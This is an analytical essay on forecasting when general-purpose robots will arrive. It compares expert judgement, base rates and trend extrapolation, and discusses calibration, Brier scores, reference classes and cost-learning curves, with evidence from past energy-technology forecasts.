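# Predicting when general-purpose robots will arrive: expert judgement, trend extrapolation and investment signals compared

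## What is being predicted, and three ways to predict it

A general-purpose robot can do many different physical tasks, in places not designed for it, without being reprogrammed for each task. Nobody sells one yet, and informed people's predictions of when it will arrive differ by decades. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, answered "This year" when asked in January 2026 how long humanoid robots would take to match human ability (TechSpot, 2026). In December Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders to expect a useful version of Optimus, the company's humanoid, in production at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026). The bank Morgan Stanley projects nearly a billion humanoids by 2050 (MIT Technology Review, cited in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). But Brooks (2026), a roboticist who has built humanoids since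 1992, expects in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different events. Huang was talking about what robots can do, Musk about factory production, Morgan Stanley about the number of robots in the world, and Brooks about dexterity. If Tesla built a million clumsy robots in 2029, Brooks could still be right.

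The word "robot" is very broad. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) defines a robot as an engineered physical object that can sense itself or its surroundings and act physically on them, which includes self-driving cars and surgical instruments. Most robots in use today are far from general-purpose. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Factories typically use these machines for fixed routines.

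"Humanoid" describes a shape, and makers use the word loosely. The Brooklyn company Reflex calls its two-metre machine a humanoid, although it has a wheeled pedestal instead of legs. A humanoid may only ever do one job, and a general-purpose robot need not look like a person. According to the Stanford review, other kinds of robot often work better for material handling and repetitive assembly. The number of humanoids is therefore a rather poor measure of the arrival of general-purpose robots, which is what most people want to know about.

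### Demonstration, product, deployment at scale

A robot can be said to "arrive" at any of three stages: laboratory demonstration, product, or deployment at scale. In a laboratory demonstration, it does the task under conditions its makers chose, perhaps only once. It becomes a product when a customer can buy or lease it and it does the task as part of what they paid for. Deployment at scale means enough robots are in ordinary use to do a noticeable share of the work. This stage has no agreed threshold, so a forecaster has to choose one.

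Huang's "this year" counts as a forecast about demonstrations, since he gave no sales figures or quantities. Musk's and Morgan Stanley's forecasts are about scale. Brooks's phrase "deployable dexterity" refers to products and the stages after them, so a very good robot hand in a laboratory would not contradict his forecast.

A product differs from a demonstration largely in its reliability. The Hindustan Times notes that doing a task once is far easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time and repeats its task 200 times a day will fail twice a day on average, and somebody has to be there to deal with each failure. In an interview with Kwon (2026), *엔비디아 부사장 "자율주행·이동로봇, 초기 상용화 진입…휴머노이드는 아직"*, Nvidia's vice-president for robotics, Deepu Talla, listed the problems to solve before robots can be deployed in fleets of millions: accuracy across varied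 tasks, reliability under repetition, safety, cost, and people's unease around the machines. He also said that very precise work with five fingers needs considerable further research. He said this in November 2026, ten months after Nvidia's chief executive gave his forecast of "this year".

Folding laundry shows how far apart the stages can be. In 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had a two-armed robot fold 50 towels it had not handled before. It folded all 50, taking roughly 25 minutes for each. A forecast made in 2009 that robots would soon fold laundry was therefore correct for laboratories. Sixteen years later the Californian company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 homes that had not been used in their training, where they folded towels, made beds and tidied living rooms. Figure reports that they finished the whole task in 56% of trials.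 This is a much harder test than one on a laboratory bench, but it is still a demonstration, and Figure assessed the results itself.

It is harder to judge whether robots have reached the product stage. 1X has taken pre-orders for NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid, since October 2025, and lists laundry among its chores. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reported that in an early press trial NEO took two minutes to fold one garment while a person in a virtual-reality headset steered every movement. 1X openly sells this kind of remote control by a person, called teleoperation, as a feature. A forecast that a household could order a laundry-folding robot by 2026 would have a decent claim to be true if teleoperation is allowed, but would look false or at best premature if it isn't. As a forecast about scale, it would be wrong in either case.

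In late 2026 the robots on sale or in pilots mostly do one simple job or a handful of them, and people remotely control many of the more impressive performances. The research firm Counterpoint, cited by the Hindustan Times, found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of the year were for entertainment, data collection or research. In factories the work is narrow. BMW says that Figure's robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours during a ten-month pilot in South Carolina in 2025, or about one part every 50 seconds. Market Business News adds that the carmaker put up extra barriers and partitions for safety. Agility Robotics' machines move bins. NDTV describes Boston Dynamics' Atlas at Hyundai and Hexagon's AEON at a BMW site as trials, not final products. Tesla has begun building Optimus in Fremont, but Musk expects the first deliveries to outside companies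 only towards the end of 2027, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus*. In the home, NEO does basic chores alone but still needs a remote operator for most tasks, according to Newsroom America. It is hard to tell how common teleoperation is across the industry. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, told reporters in May that most of the humanoids people see are either teleoperated or confined to very specific paths and chores. That is a supplier's impression from a trade event, and it doesn't separate the two limitations.

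### Inside view, outside view and money

An inside view is a forecast reasoned from the details of the case, such as what works, what is missing and how long the missing parts should take. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, reasons this way in the Hindustan Times. He argues that AI can already string steps together into a complex task, so once a robot can reliably perform single acts of dexterity, the rest will follow. He expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself, which would be a laboratory demonstration. The argument is coherent, but it depends heavily on robots first becoming reliable at those single acts.

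An outside view sets most of those details aside and bases the prediction on how similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out. Brooks estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that software then typically needs twenty years or more to spread, and that hardware needs longer. One of his cases is the self-driving car. He attended a talk about one driving on a freeway near Munich in 1987. Nearly forty years later, driverless taxis carry passengers in San Francisco but are still a tiny share of the cars there.

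Applying that history to robots takes judgement, because the forecaster has to decide which robot corresponds to the Munich car. Counting from the Berkeley towels gives a date sixteen years earlier than counting from Figure's 30 homes. The choice of reference class matters at least as much. In the scorecard, Brooks admits that he did not foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, a very complicated piece of hardware. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times eight years later, a growth rate of 38% a year. A forecaster who used Falcon 9 as the precedent for robots would predict a much earlier date without having learned anything new about robots. I think that precedent has limited use, though, because Falcon 9 already worked when this growth began, so it is relevant mainly to the step from product to scale.

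Trend extrapolation is an outside view that uses earlier values of the same series as its past cases. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025, or a halving about every 13 months. Two more years at that rate would bring it to roughly 47,000 yuan, or about $6,500. The projection includes no reason for the price to keep falling. The average also falls when buyers switch to smaller models, and a lower price doesn't necessarily mean that the robots are capable.

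The third method infers an arrival date from the investment signal, which consists of funding rounds, valuations and market forecasts. These give some indication of when a technology will become profitable. Unitree's shares rose by more than 400% on their first day of trading in August 2026, which suggests that investors expect it to become a large business fairly soon. The rise also means that valuations of the company based on the issue price and the market price differed more than fivefold within a day. Investors could be right about Unitree even if its robots never do household chores such as laundry, provided that enough laboratories and entertainers keep buying them.

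A forecaster of any type can use more than one method. Brooks is a domain expert, someone who builds or studies robots professionally, but much of his case is historical. He also takes an inside view, arguing that humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. When he and an optimistic founder disagree, they disagree partly about which history is relevant.

### Where the distinction comes from

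In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew the underlying distinction between information about the case at hand and information about the distribution of outcomes in similar cases. They argued that people rely on the first kind and neglect the second. Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo used the names "inside view" and "outside view" in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993).

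Kahneman's favourite illustration was a failure of his own from the 1970s, when he joined a team in Israel that was writing a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long the team would need to finish a draft, and all the answers fell between 18 and 30 months. He then asked one member, an expert in curriculum development, how similar teams had fared from the same point. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, by which time the education ministry had lost its enthusiasm.

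This is one anecdote, and the base rate in it came from one man's memory. It is useful because the expert knew the relevant history and still wrote down an estimate in line with everyone else's. He had not thought to use that history until somebody asked.

Kahneman and Tversky also proposed a way to correct intuitive forecasts. The forecaster picks a reference class, finds its average outcome, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, and judges how well such estimates have matched outcomes in the past. The forecaster then moves the estimate towards the average, and moves it further the weaker the match has been. Suppose comparable machines took 20 years on average to go from demonstration to wide use, an engineer expects this one to take 4, and the correlation between such estimates and the outcomes is 0.3. The corrected forecast is 20 + 0.3 × (4 − 20), or 15.2 years. With a correlation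 of 0.9 it would be 5.6 years. Much of the disagreement about robot forecasts is in effect about that correlation and that average, and neither is easy to measure for general-purpose robots.

### How to score a forecast

Testing any of these methods requires resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the event has happened. Robot forecasts often lack them. Fortune (2026) reported that a January press release from Nvidia quoted Huang as saying "the ChatGPT moment for robotics is here", while in his keynote he called the same moment for physical AI "nearly here". Nobody can mark either statement right or wrong without a definition of that moment. A usable question would set specific conditions, each of which could change the answer. For example, it could ask whether, by the end of 2027, a company will have delivered to at least 1,000 paying households a robot that folds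 a mixed basket of laundry, with no remote operator, in 95% of attempts.

Brooks ran into this problem with his own predictions and added a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases where a technology seems to have arrived but still gets undisclosed human help. He also expects the word "humanoid" to broaden to include machines with wheels, three arms or suction cups. If he is right, some forecasts about humanoids will come true partly because the word changed meaning.

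When questions have clear criteria and forecasters state probabilities, we can measure calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. Calibration alone is a weak test, because someone who gives every question the historical average can be well calibrated without showing which events are more likely than others.

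The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, rewards calibration and discrimination together. In its common form for yes-or-no questions it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. Suppose that one forecaster gives the laundry robot 80%, another gives it 30%, and the robot arrives on time:

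(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04  
(0.3 − 1)² = 0.49

If it had not arrived, the scores would have been 0.64 and 0.09. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Exaggerating also makes a forecaster's score worse on average. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). No forecaster can change the second term, so the expected score is lowest when q equals p.

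A single question reveals very little about forecasting skill, because a careless forecaster can beat a careful one by luck. The method needs dozens of resolved questions, and forecasts about general-purpose robots have so far produced few. Many of the best-known forecasts cannot be scored at all because they give a date without a probability. Forecasts also differ in how soon they can be resolved. A prediction that something will happen "this year" can be checked within twelve months, provided that someone defines what would count. A better robot hand could refute Brooks's claim about dexterity at any time, but nobody can confirm the claim before 2036.

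## When each method should be trusted: the theoretical arguments

Few forecasts about general-purpose robots have come due, so we can't yet use their track record to decide whom to believe. But psychologists have spent decades studying which kinds of work make an experienced person's judgement reliable. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of people such as firefighters, worked on this question together. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they named two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition.

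The first condition is a regular environment, with stable links between the cues a person can observe and what happens next. The second is long practice with quick, clear feedback, so that the person can learn those links. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can spot a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive. Stock-pickers do not meet the first, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but develops only under conditions like these.

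### A roboticist's two kinds of knowledge

A roboticist who changes a gripper finds out within minutes whether the robot still drops the cup. Friction and gravity work the same way every day, so years of this feedback should make roboticists good at judging what robots can do now and which fault will show up next.

Roboticists get less practice at predicting dates ten years away. Even a forty-year career leaves time for only about four such forecasts to come due one after another, and each would probably concern different machines. The environment is also less regular, because the date depends on ideas nobody has had yet, on funding and on law. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some of a profession's tasks but not others, and they think it is the rule among professionals. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict temperature better than hail. Experts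 may carry the confidence they earned on questions they judge well over to questions where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". People can't tell by introspection which of their intuitions rest on skill, so a roboticist's certainty about a forecast for 2035 is weak evidence that the forecast is right.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, whereas a roboticist can set out an explicit argument for a date, whose steps other people can check. But the argument usually includes an estimate of how long an unsolved problem will take, and that estimate tends to be a hunch.

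The same paper gives reasons both to trust and to doubt base rates. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between clinicians' judgements and mechanical rules, mostly in psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63 comparisons and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Rules do better where cues are weak because they use those cues consistently. But a rule needs a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Robot forecasting has no agreed threshold for deployment at scale, people dispute which cases are similar, and optimists say that conditions have just changed. Forecasters are therefore using both expert judgement and base rates outside the settings where research has shown they work.

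### The planning fallacy and the opposite mistake

The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. Kahneman's curriculum team was an example. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured it in 37 psychology students finishing their honours theses. On average the students expected to need 33.9 more days but took 55.5, not counting four who had still not finished when the researchers stopped keeping records. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it could.

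The estimates were still informative, because students who predicted a later date tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. Likewise, a company's dates for its robots could all be too early and still correctly show which tasks are harder.

Buehler and colleagues asked people to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. Participants described the steps ahead and rarely mentioned past projects. They blamed earlier delays on outside events that seemed unlikely to recur. Reminding them of their record did not reduce their optimism unless they also had to work out how it applied to the current task. Even then, the average size of their errors did not shrink, because their predictions were now too late about as often as too early. Adding a few years to a founder's predicted date might similarly remove the bias without making the forecast much more precise.

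In the last experiment, 123 other students predicted when the first group would finish a computer assignment. The students doing the assignment predicted 5.5 days, the observers predicted 8.5, and the actual average was 6.8. Neither group was significantly more accurate, but the observers were about four times as likely to mention possible problems. A professor commenting on Tesla's schedule is in the observers' position, although developing a new kind of machine is very different from finishing a week's homework.

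Domain experts have another reason to predict too late a date. Someone who has worked on robot hands for thirty years can list every obstacle and knows how long each has resisted the known methods, but can't know which ones a new method will overcome. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives an example from physics. Some materials lose all electrical resistance when they are very cold, and physicists understood a theory from 1957 to rule this out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found the effect near that limit in an unexpected family of ceramics, and by 1988 they had reached about 125 kelvin.

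Robotics has its own example. In 1985 Brooks and two researchers in Toulouse independently worked out how a wandering robot could correct its map. When the robot recognises a place it has been before, it can measure how far its position estimate has drifted and adjust its earlier measurements. Hundreds of people then spent twenty years trying to make this practical. According to Brooks, in *Deployment at scale takes decades*, visual mapping became practical at large scale only with cheap graphics processors, which demand from deep learning had made plentiful. A pessimist in 1985 would have been right about the timing, but an expert listing the obstacles to robot mapping that year would be unlikely to have foreseen that graphics processors would remove them.

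### What founders and sceptics stand to gain

Founders would give early dates even if every roboticist were honest and unbiased. If roboticists' estimates were spread evenly between 5 and 35 years, and only those who expected success within 10 years started companies, the profession's average would be 20 years and the founders' average would be 7.5. Investors then choose among the founders, which probably favours early dates again.

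Self-interest adds to the bias from selection, because an early date helps a company raise money, hire engineers and win customers. Buehler and colleagues note that promoters of large public works may deliberately understate time and cost to get approval, and robot companies have a similar incentive.

Sceptics have interests too. Brooks's company, Robust AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for customers and investors. While criticising the remote staff behind Waymo's driverless taxis in his July 2026 review of his predictions, Brooks points out that his own company's robots need no such help. He also says that he wants to "claim accuracy" for his forecasts, so he has a reputation to defend. In his essay about robot mapping, he argues for steady research funding partly on the premise that deployment is slow. Robust AI's website carries an article from The New York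 Times about his doubts. Brooks sounded more optimistic when he was chairman of an earlier start-up, Heartland Robotics. In his talk *Robotics*, he claimed that the world still underestimated the field and showed a slide headed "Hockey Stick Growth".

Having an interest doesn't make either side wrong, and their arguments still have to be answered. An interest shows which way a forecast probably leans, but not how far. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Nvidia gains from enthusiasm about robots, so robotics vice-president Deepu Talla's caution about five-fingered work is better evidence than the chief executive's prediction of "this year".

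### The reference class problem

An outside view avoids many of these biases, but it needs a reference class, and every event belongs to many. Smokers, marathon runners and 50-year-olds have different death rates, and one man can belong to all three groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that don't define probability as a frequency.

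An insurer can partly overcome the reference class problem by checking, over thousands of customers, which grouping best predicted deaths. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* similarly argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. By that argument, they cannot solve it for predicting the arrival of general-purpose robots, which is an individual case.

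Humanoids fit at least four classes.

| Class | What humanoids share with it | How fast it spread |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arms | Motors, gearboxes, factory customers | About five million in use in 2025, 64 years after General Motors installed the first |
| Cars | Heavy, expensive and able to injure people | About 60% of American families by the late 1920s, some 20 years after Ford's Model T |
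| Smartphones | Cameras, motion sensors, electronics factories | More than half of American adults by 2013, six years after the first iPhone |
| AI software | Neural networks that makers can copy at almost no cost | An estimated 100 million monthly users of ChatGPT two months after its release |

If a household robot worth buying went on sale in 2030, most American homes would have one by about 2036 at the pace of smartphone adoption, or by about 2050 at the pace of car adoption. If household robots spread like industrial arms, that might never happen, since after six decades there is about one arm for every 1,600 people. These comparisons are loose because they mix adults, families and users. The starting dates are also disputable. Smartphones took 19 years if the count begins in 1994, when IBM sold a touchscreen phone with email.

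There are decent arguments for comparing robots with either smartphones or cars. Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, points out that smartphones have given robots cheap cameras and motion sensors, that electric scooters have given them motors and batteries, and that the $3 processors in home appliances are more powerful than the main computers of robots from 15 years ago. The smartphone is therefore a fair guide to the cost of parts. The car looks like a closer comparison for safety, because a robot may have to lift a pan of hot water near a child.

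The outside view does not determine which reference class to use. To choose well, a forecaster has to decide what is holding robots back: AI is the natural class if it is the control software, and robot arms or cars are if it is mechanical wear or the risk of injury. That is an inside-view judgement, so the outside view still depends on expertise, but the forecaster uses it to select the cases instead of to estimate the date.

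Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks people claim the authority of this method too easily. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he reserves "reference class" for a fairly large set of closely similar cases and calls anything looser an analogy. He had the impression that only about 20% of the uses of "outside view" he came across involved reference classes at all. One reviewer replied that "outside view" remains useful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments about mechanisms. Both points seem right. By Kokotajlo's standard, though, each comparison in the table is an analogy, and a forecaster who relies on just one is making a weaker argument than "base rate" suggests.

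### Has something changed?

Optimists can reject all four precedents by claiming a structural break, meaning that the process behind the data has changed in a way that makes older data a poor guide. For decades engineers programmed robots by hand for each task. Now neural networks learn tasks from examples, so on this argument we can infer little about the next ten years from the slow progress of the past.

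Trends do sometimes break. Grace and her colleagues examined 37 technology trends and found ten events that each brought more than a century's progress at the previous rate. Explosives, for example, had taken about a thousand years to go from roughly half the strength of TNT to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. The researchers were looking for such jumps, so the 37 trends are not a random sample, and AI Impacts, which ran the project, considers large jumps rare.

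A jump in performance doesn't necessarily bring wide use. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, was faster than ships, which took more than a week, but it needed 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. The next working cable came eight years later. Similarly, a sudden improvement in robot hands could barely change when robots are deployed at scale.

Other jumps come from steady progress that crosses a threshold. Early aircraft improved gradually, but they couldn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When two pilots managed it in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the fastest liners. Household robots might similarly become more reliable for years with little effect on sales, until people no longer have to watch them. An engineer who tracked failure rates might foresee the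 resulting jump in sales, which a forecaster extrapolating past sales would miss.

The standard reply is that people nearly always think their own time is special. When a reader suggested to Brooks that technology cycles were getting shorter, perhaps ten years now instead of fifty, he answered that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake in all his examples. He also lists past enthusiasms that came to little, including expert systems, molecular nanotechnology, the metaverse and Hyperloop, whose companies have all shut down. The list is a fair warning, but it contains only failures, so it can't show how often such claims are wrong.

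A claimed break may be real even if few such claims have been. Suppose that one claimed break in ten is real, and that we are four times as likely to see robots working in unfamiliar homes if this break is real than if it isn't. Seeing them would raise the odds that it is real from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. Nobody has measured either input, so the exact figure means little, but a single average date can still mislead. If a real break meant wide use in 5 years and its absence meant 25, the average would be about 19 years, which neither side expects. Stating both dates with their probabilities is more informative.

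### Brooks's four time scales

In *Four Time Scales*, published on 1 August 2026, Brooks argues that people make bad predictions because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds: research, hype, deployment and economic change. The research and deployment times he gives are part of this argument.

Research is slow, but once an idea works solidly in the laboratory, a "gold rush" often follows, with major new tweaks every six months or so. Hype moves even faster. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, but a year later nearly every bus with an AI advertisement was advertising agents. Deployment is slow, taking more than twenty years for hardware. Economic change is slowest. Brooks says electrification, commercial aviation and container shipping each needed more than fifty years of deployment at scale to reshape the economy. People see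 the six-month tweaks and expect sales to move at the same speed.

If a reliable general-purpose robot went on sale in 2030, these figures imply that mass adoption would come after 2050 and that the economy would be reshaped around 2100. Morgan Stanley's projection of nearly a billion humanoids by 2050 would then be much too early.

Self-driving cars and robot mapping fit the scheme well, but neural networks fit less neatly. Brooks counts sixty years of research on them, starting from a 1943 paper, which is three times the top of his usual range of ten to twenty years. Because he allows that some ideas take much longer, only a fast case could count against the scheme.

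His software example is Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991, which Microsoft adopted 21 years later, in 2012. But Microsoft's decision is a late endpoint. Google's Android, which is built on Linux, launched in 2008 and had a billion monthly users by 2014.

Smartphones and ChatGPT are the clearest cases against Brooks, since both reached a mass public far sooner than his figures allow. His partial answer is that software copies easily "if the machines already exist". ChatGPT spread through computers and phones that people already owned, and smartphones used existing mobile networks. General-purpose robots have no such base, and somebody has to build, deliver and repair each one. These cases therefore weaken his general rule more than his forecast for robots. ChatGPT would be a much better precedent if companies first sold millions of limited humanoids whose bodies and hands were good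 enough for general work, because a software update might then spread new abilities very quickly.

Brooks also chose his examples knowing how they had turned out, and he gives no rule for including or leaving out a technology. In his favour, he has watched several technologies for thirty years or more, and iRobot, which he co-founded, has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. Few roboticists have had as much feedback on slow deployments, though his comes from only a handful of cases.

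### What the record should show if these arguments are right

Roboticists should be best at predicting whether specific obstacles will be overcome in the next year or two, such as whether a robot hand will be able to tie shoelaces. Over longer periods, their ranking of which tasks are harder should be more reliable than their dates. Founders' dates should usually turn out to be too early, and dates from experts judging other people's projects should sometimes turn out to be too late, especially for laboratory demonstrations.

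Base rates should do better at predicting how long it takes to get from product to deployment at scale, because factories, repairs, regulation and customers' habits slow down one technology after another. If experts' ten-year sales forecasts proved more accurate than the averages from past cases, that would be strong evidence against this reasoning.

Neither historical averages nor expert judgement should be good at predicting sudden breaks from past trends. Historical averages contain little warning of them, and experts who know the old methods best may dismiss the new one. The most likely exception is a break that occurs when something people already measure crosses a threshold, such as a robot failure rate that falls steadily to the level a household would accept.

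## How experts and trend models have done across many technologies

Many forecasts about solar panels, weapons, chemicals and computer chips have reached their target dates, unlike robot forecasts. Researchers score experts by comparing their old forecasts with what happened. They score trend models by hindcasting, which means fitting a model to data up to some past year and comparing its forecast with the later data. Most hindcasting work is about cost, because long cost records are available.

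### Two laws of falling cost

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for the broader claim that a technology's cost falls by a steady percentage each year:

cost = A × e^(−kt)

Here t is time in years and k is the rate of decline. Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, in which cost depends on how much the industry has ever made:

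cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, every doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. A government can therefore speed up the fall by buying more of the product, whereas under Moore's law the cost falls whether or not anyone buys it.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such formulas by hindcasting 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. One formula combined the two and fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it. Differences in predictability between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between formulas.

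The two laws perform so similarly because output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case Nagy and colleagues studied. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate g while cost falls at a steady rate k, Wright's law holds automatically, with b = k/g. For example, according to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, the cost of electric-vehicle batteries falls 28% with each doubling of cumulative output, and production grows 60% a year. Output therefore doubles about every 18 months, so the cost falls about 20% a year and both laws give the same forecast. The forecasts would differ if growth in cumulative output slowed to 10% a year. Wright's law would then predict a fall of only about 4% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 20%.

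Such slowdowns are rare in the data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law overshoots, the other usually does too, by a similar amount. Citing both laws in support of a date therefore means counting much the same evidence twice.

### How quickly a trend forecast goes wrong

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much error to expect from extending a cost trend. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by an average amount μ plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. Each shock carries over into later years, so if a shortage of materials raises the cost this year, next year's decline starts from the higher cost.

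The forecaster doesn't know μ, so they average the last m yearly changes (which takes m + 1 years of prices) and project that average τ years ahead. The forecast error then has two parts:

error = τ × (true μ − estimated μ) + the sum of τ future shocks

The future shocks are independent and each has variance σ², so together they contribute τσ². The estimated drift is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is σ²/m. The forecast multiplies that mistake by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ² and gives τ²σ²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

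variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast six years ahead:

m = 3: σ²(6 + 36/3) = 18σ²  
m = 20: σ²(6 + 36/20) = 7.8σ²

Farmer and Lafond estimate σ at 0.15 for solar modules. At that value, a one-standard-deviation error in a six-year forecast is a factor of about 1.9 if the trend is estimated from three yearly changes, and about 1.5 if it is estimated from twenty. Even an infinitely long record would leave a variance of 6σ², or an error factor of about 1.4, because past data can't remove the uncertainty from future shocks.

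This calculation understates the uncertainty from a short record because it assumes that the forecaster knows σ. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate σ from the same few changes. The expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated σ, then grows by a further factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 1.12 when m is 20 and infinite when m is 3. Three changes are too few to put a sensible error bar on a trend, and the public series on humanoid production are about that short.

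Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The main reason seems to be that years of faster and slower improvement cluster together. The formula fitted well once they corrected for this, which raises the 7.8σ² above to about 13.6σ².

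The sample makes the method look slightly better than it is. The researchers began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. Someone forecasting in the middle of the record would not have known which ones to drop. The researchers also found that the faster a technology's cost falls, the noisier the decline, so forecasts based on the steepest trends, which people most like to extrapolate, have the widest error bars.

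Output seems harder to extrapolate than cost. Farmer and Lafond say that production is more likely to stray from exponential growth. They noted that a simple extrapolation would have solar power supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027, which now looks too high. The research group Ember put solar at about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only a fraction of all energy use. Farmer and Lafond contrasted the extrapolation with an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels would generate 16% of electricity in 2050, which now looks too slow.

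### Experts and models on the same costs

A fair comparison requires experts and models to forecast the same things. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made one for energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, which are structured surveys that ask for a range as well as a best guess. The researchers generated the model forecasts with four versions of Wright's or Moore's law, starting from various past years, and compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of cell that make hydrogen from water.

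The models' median forecasts were closer than the experts' to the 2019 cost for five of the six technologies. The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the true value 90% of the time, also contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. This is probably partly because experts tend to give narrower ranges, and a wide enough range will contain almost any value. But the width of the ranges can't explain why the models' medians were closer.

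For five of the six technologies, costs fell faster than the median forecasts from either experts or trend models implied. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector.

CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from an Italian climate research centre, says the result does not show that models beat experts in most cases. It notes that the forecasts covered at most ten years and that some of the experts' ranges contained the right answer. This caution is justified. Solar, wind and hydrogen all benefited from the same push for clean energy, so the six tests are closer to two or three independent ones.

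Wind power shows that both methods can miss badly. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that experts surveyed in 2020 expected future costs 50% lower than experts had predicted in 2015. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, says that even the 2015 experts' low-cost estimates, to which they had given a 10% probability, were too high. It also estimates that each doubling of onshore wind capacity in those five years cut costs by 35–46%, two to four times the long-run rate, so a forecaster who relied on Wright's law instead would also have been too pessimistic.

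Experts seem to have done worse on batteries. According to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, a curve fitted to 1,100 expert forecasts had battery packs reaching about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. The researchers prefer a learning curve, which matches past prices almost perfectly, but they fitted it to those same prices, so the match is little evidence of how well it would have predicted them. Forecasters don't seem to have fully corrected for these errors. *Clean technology cost projections* finds that many projections are still too pessimistic, above all for solar and batteries.

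Experts can also be too optimistic about technology. Farmer and Lafond cite American nuclear power, where cost forecasts were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. The common failing is overconfidence, rather than consistent optimism or pessimism. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) say in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that, in reviews of past forecasts, the true value fell outside the experts' ranges too often.

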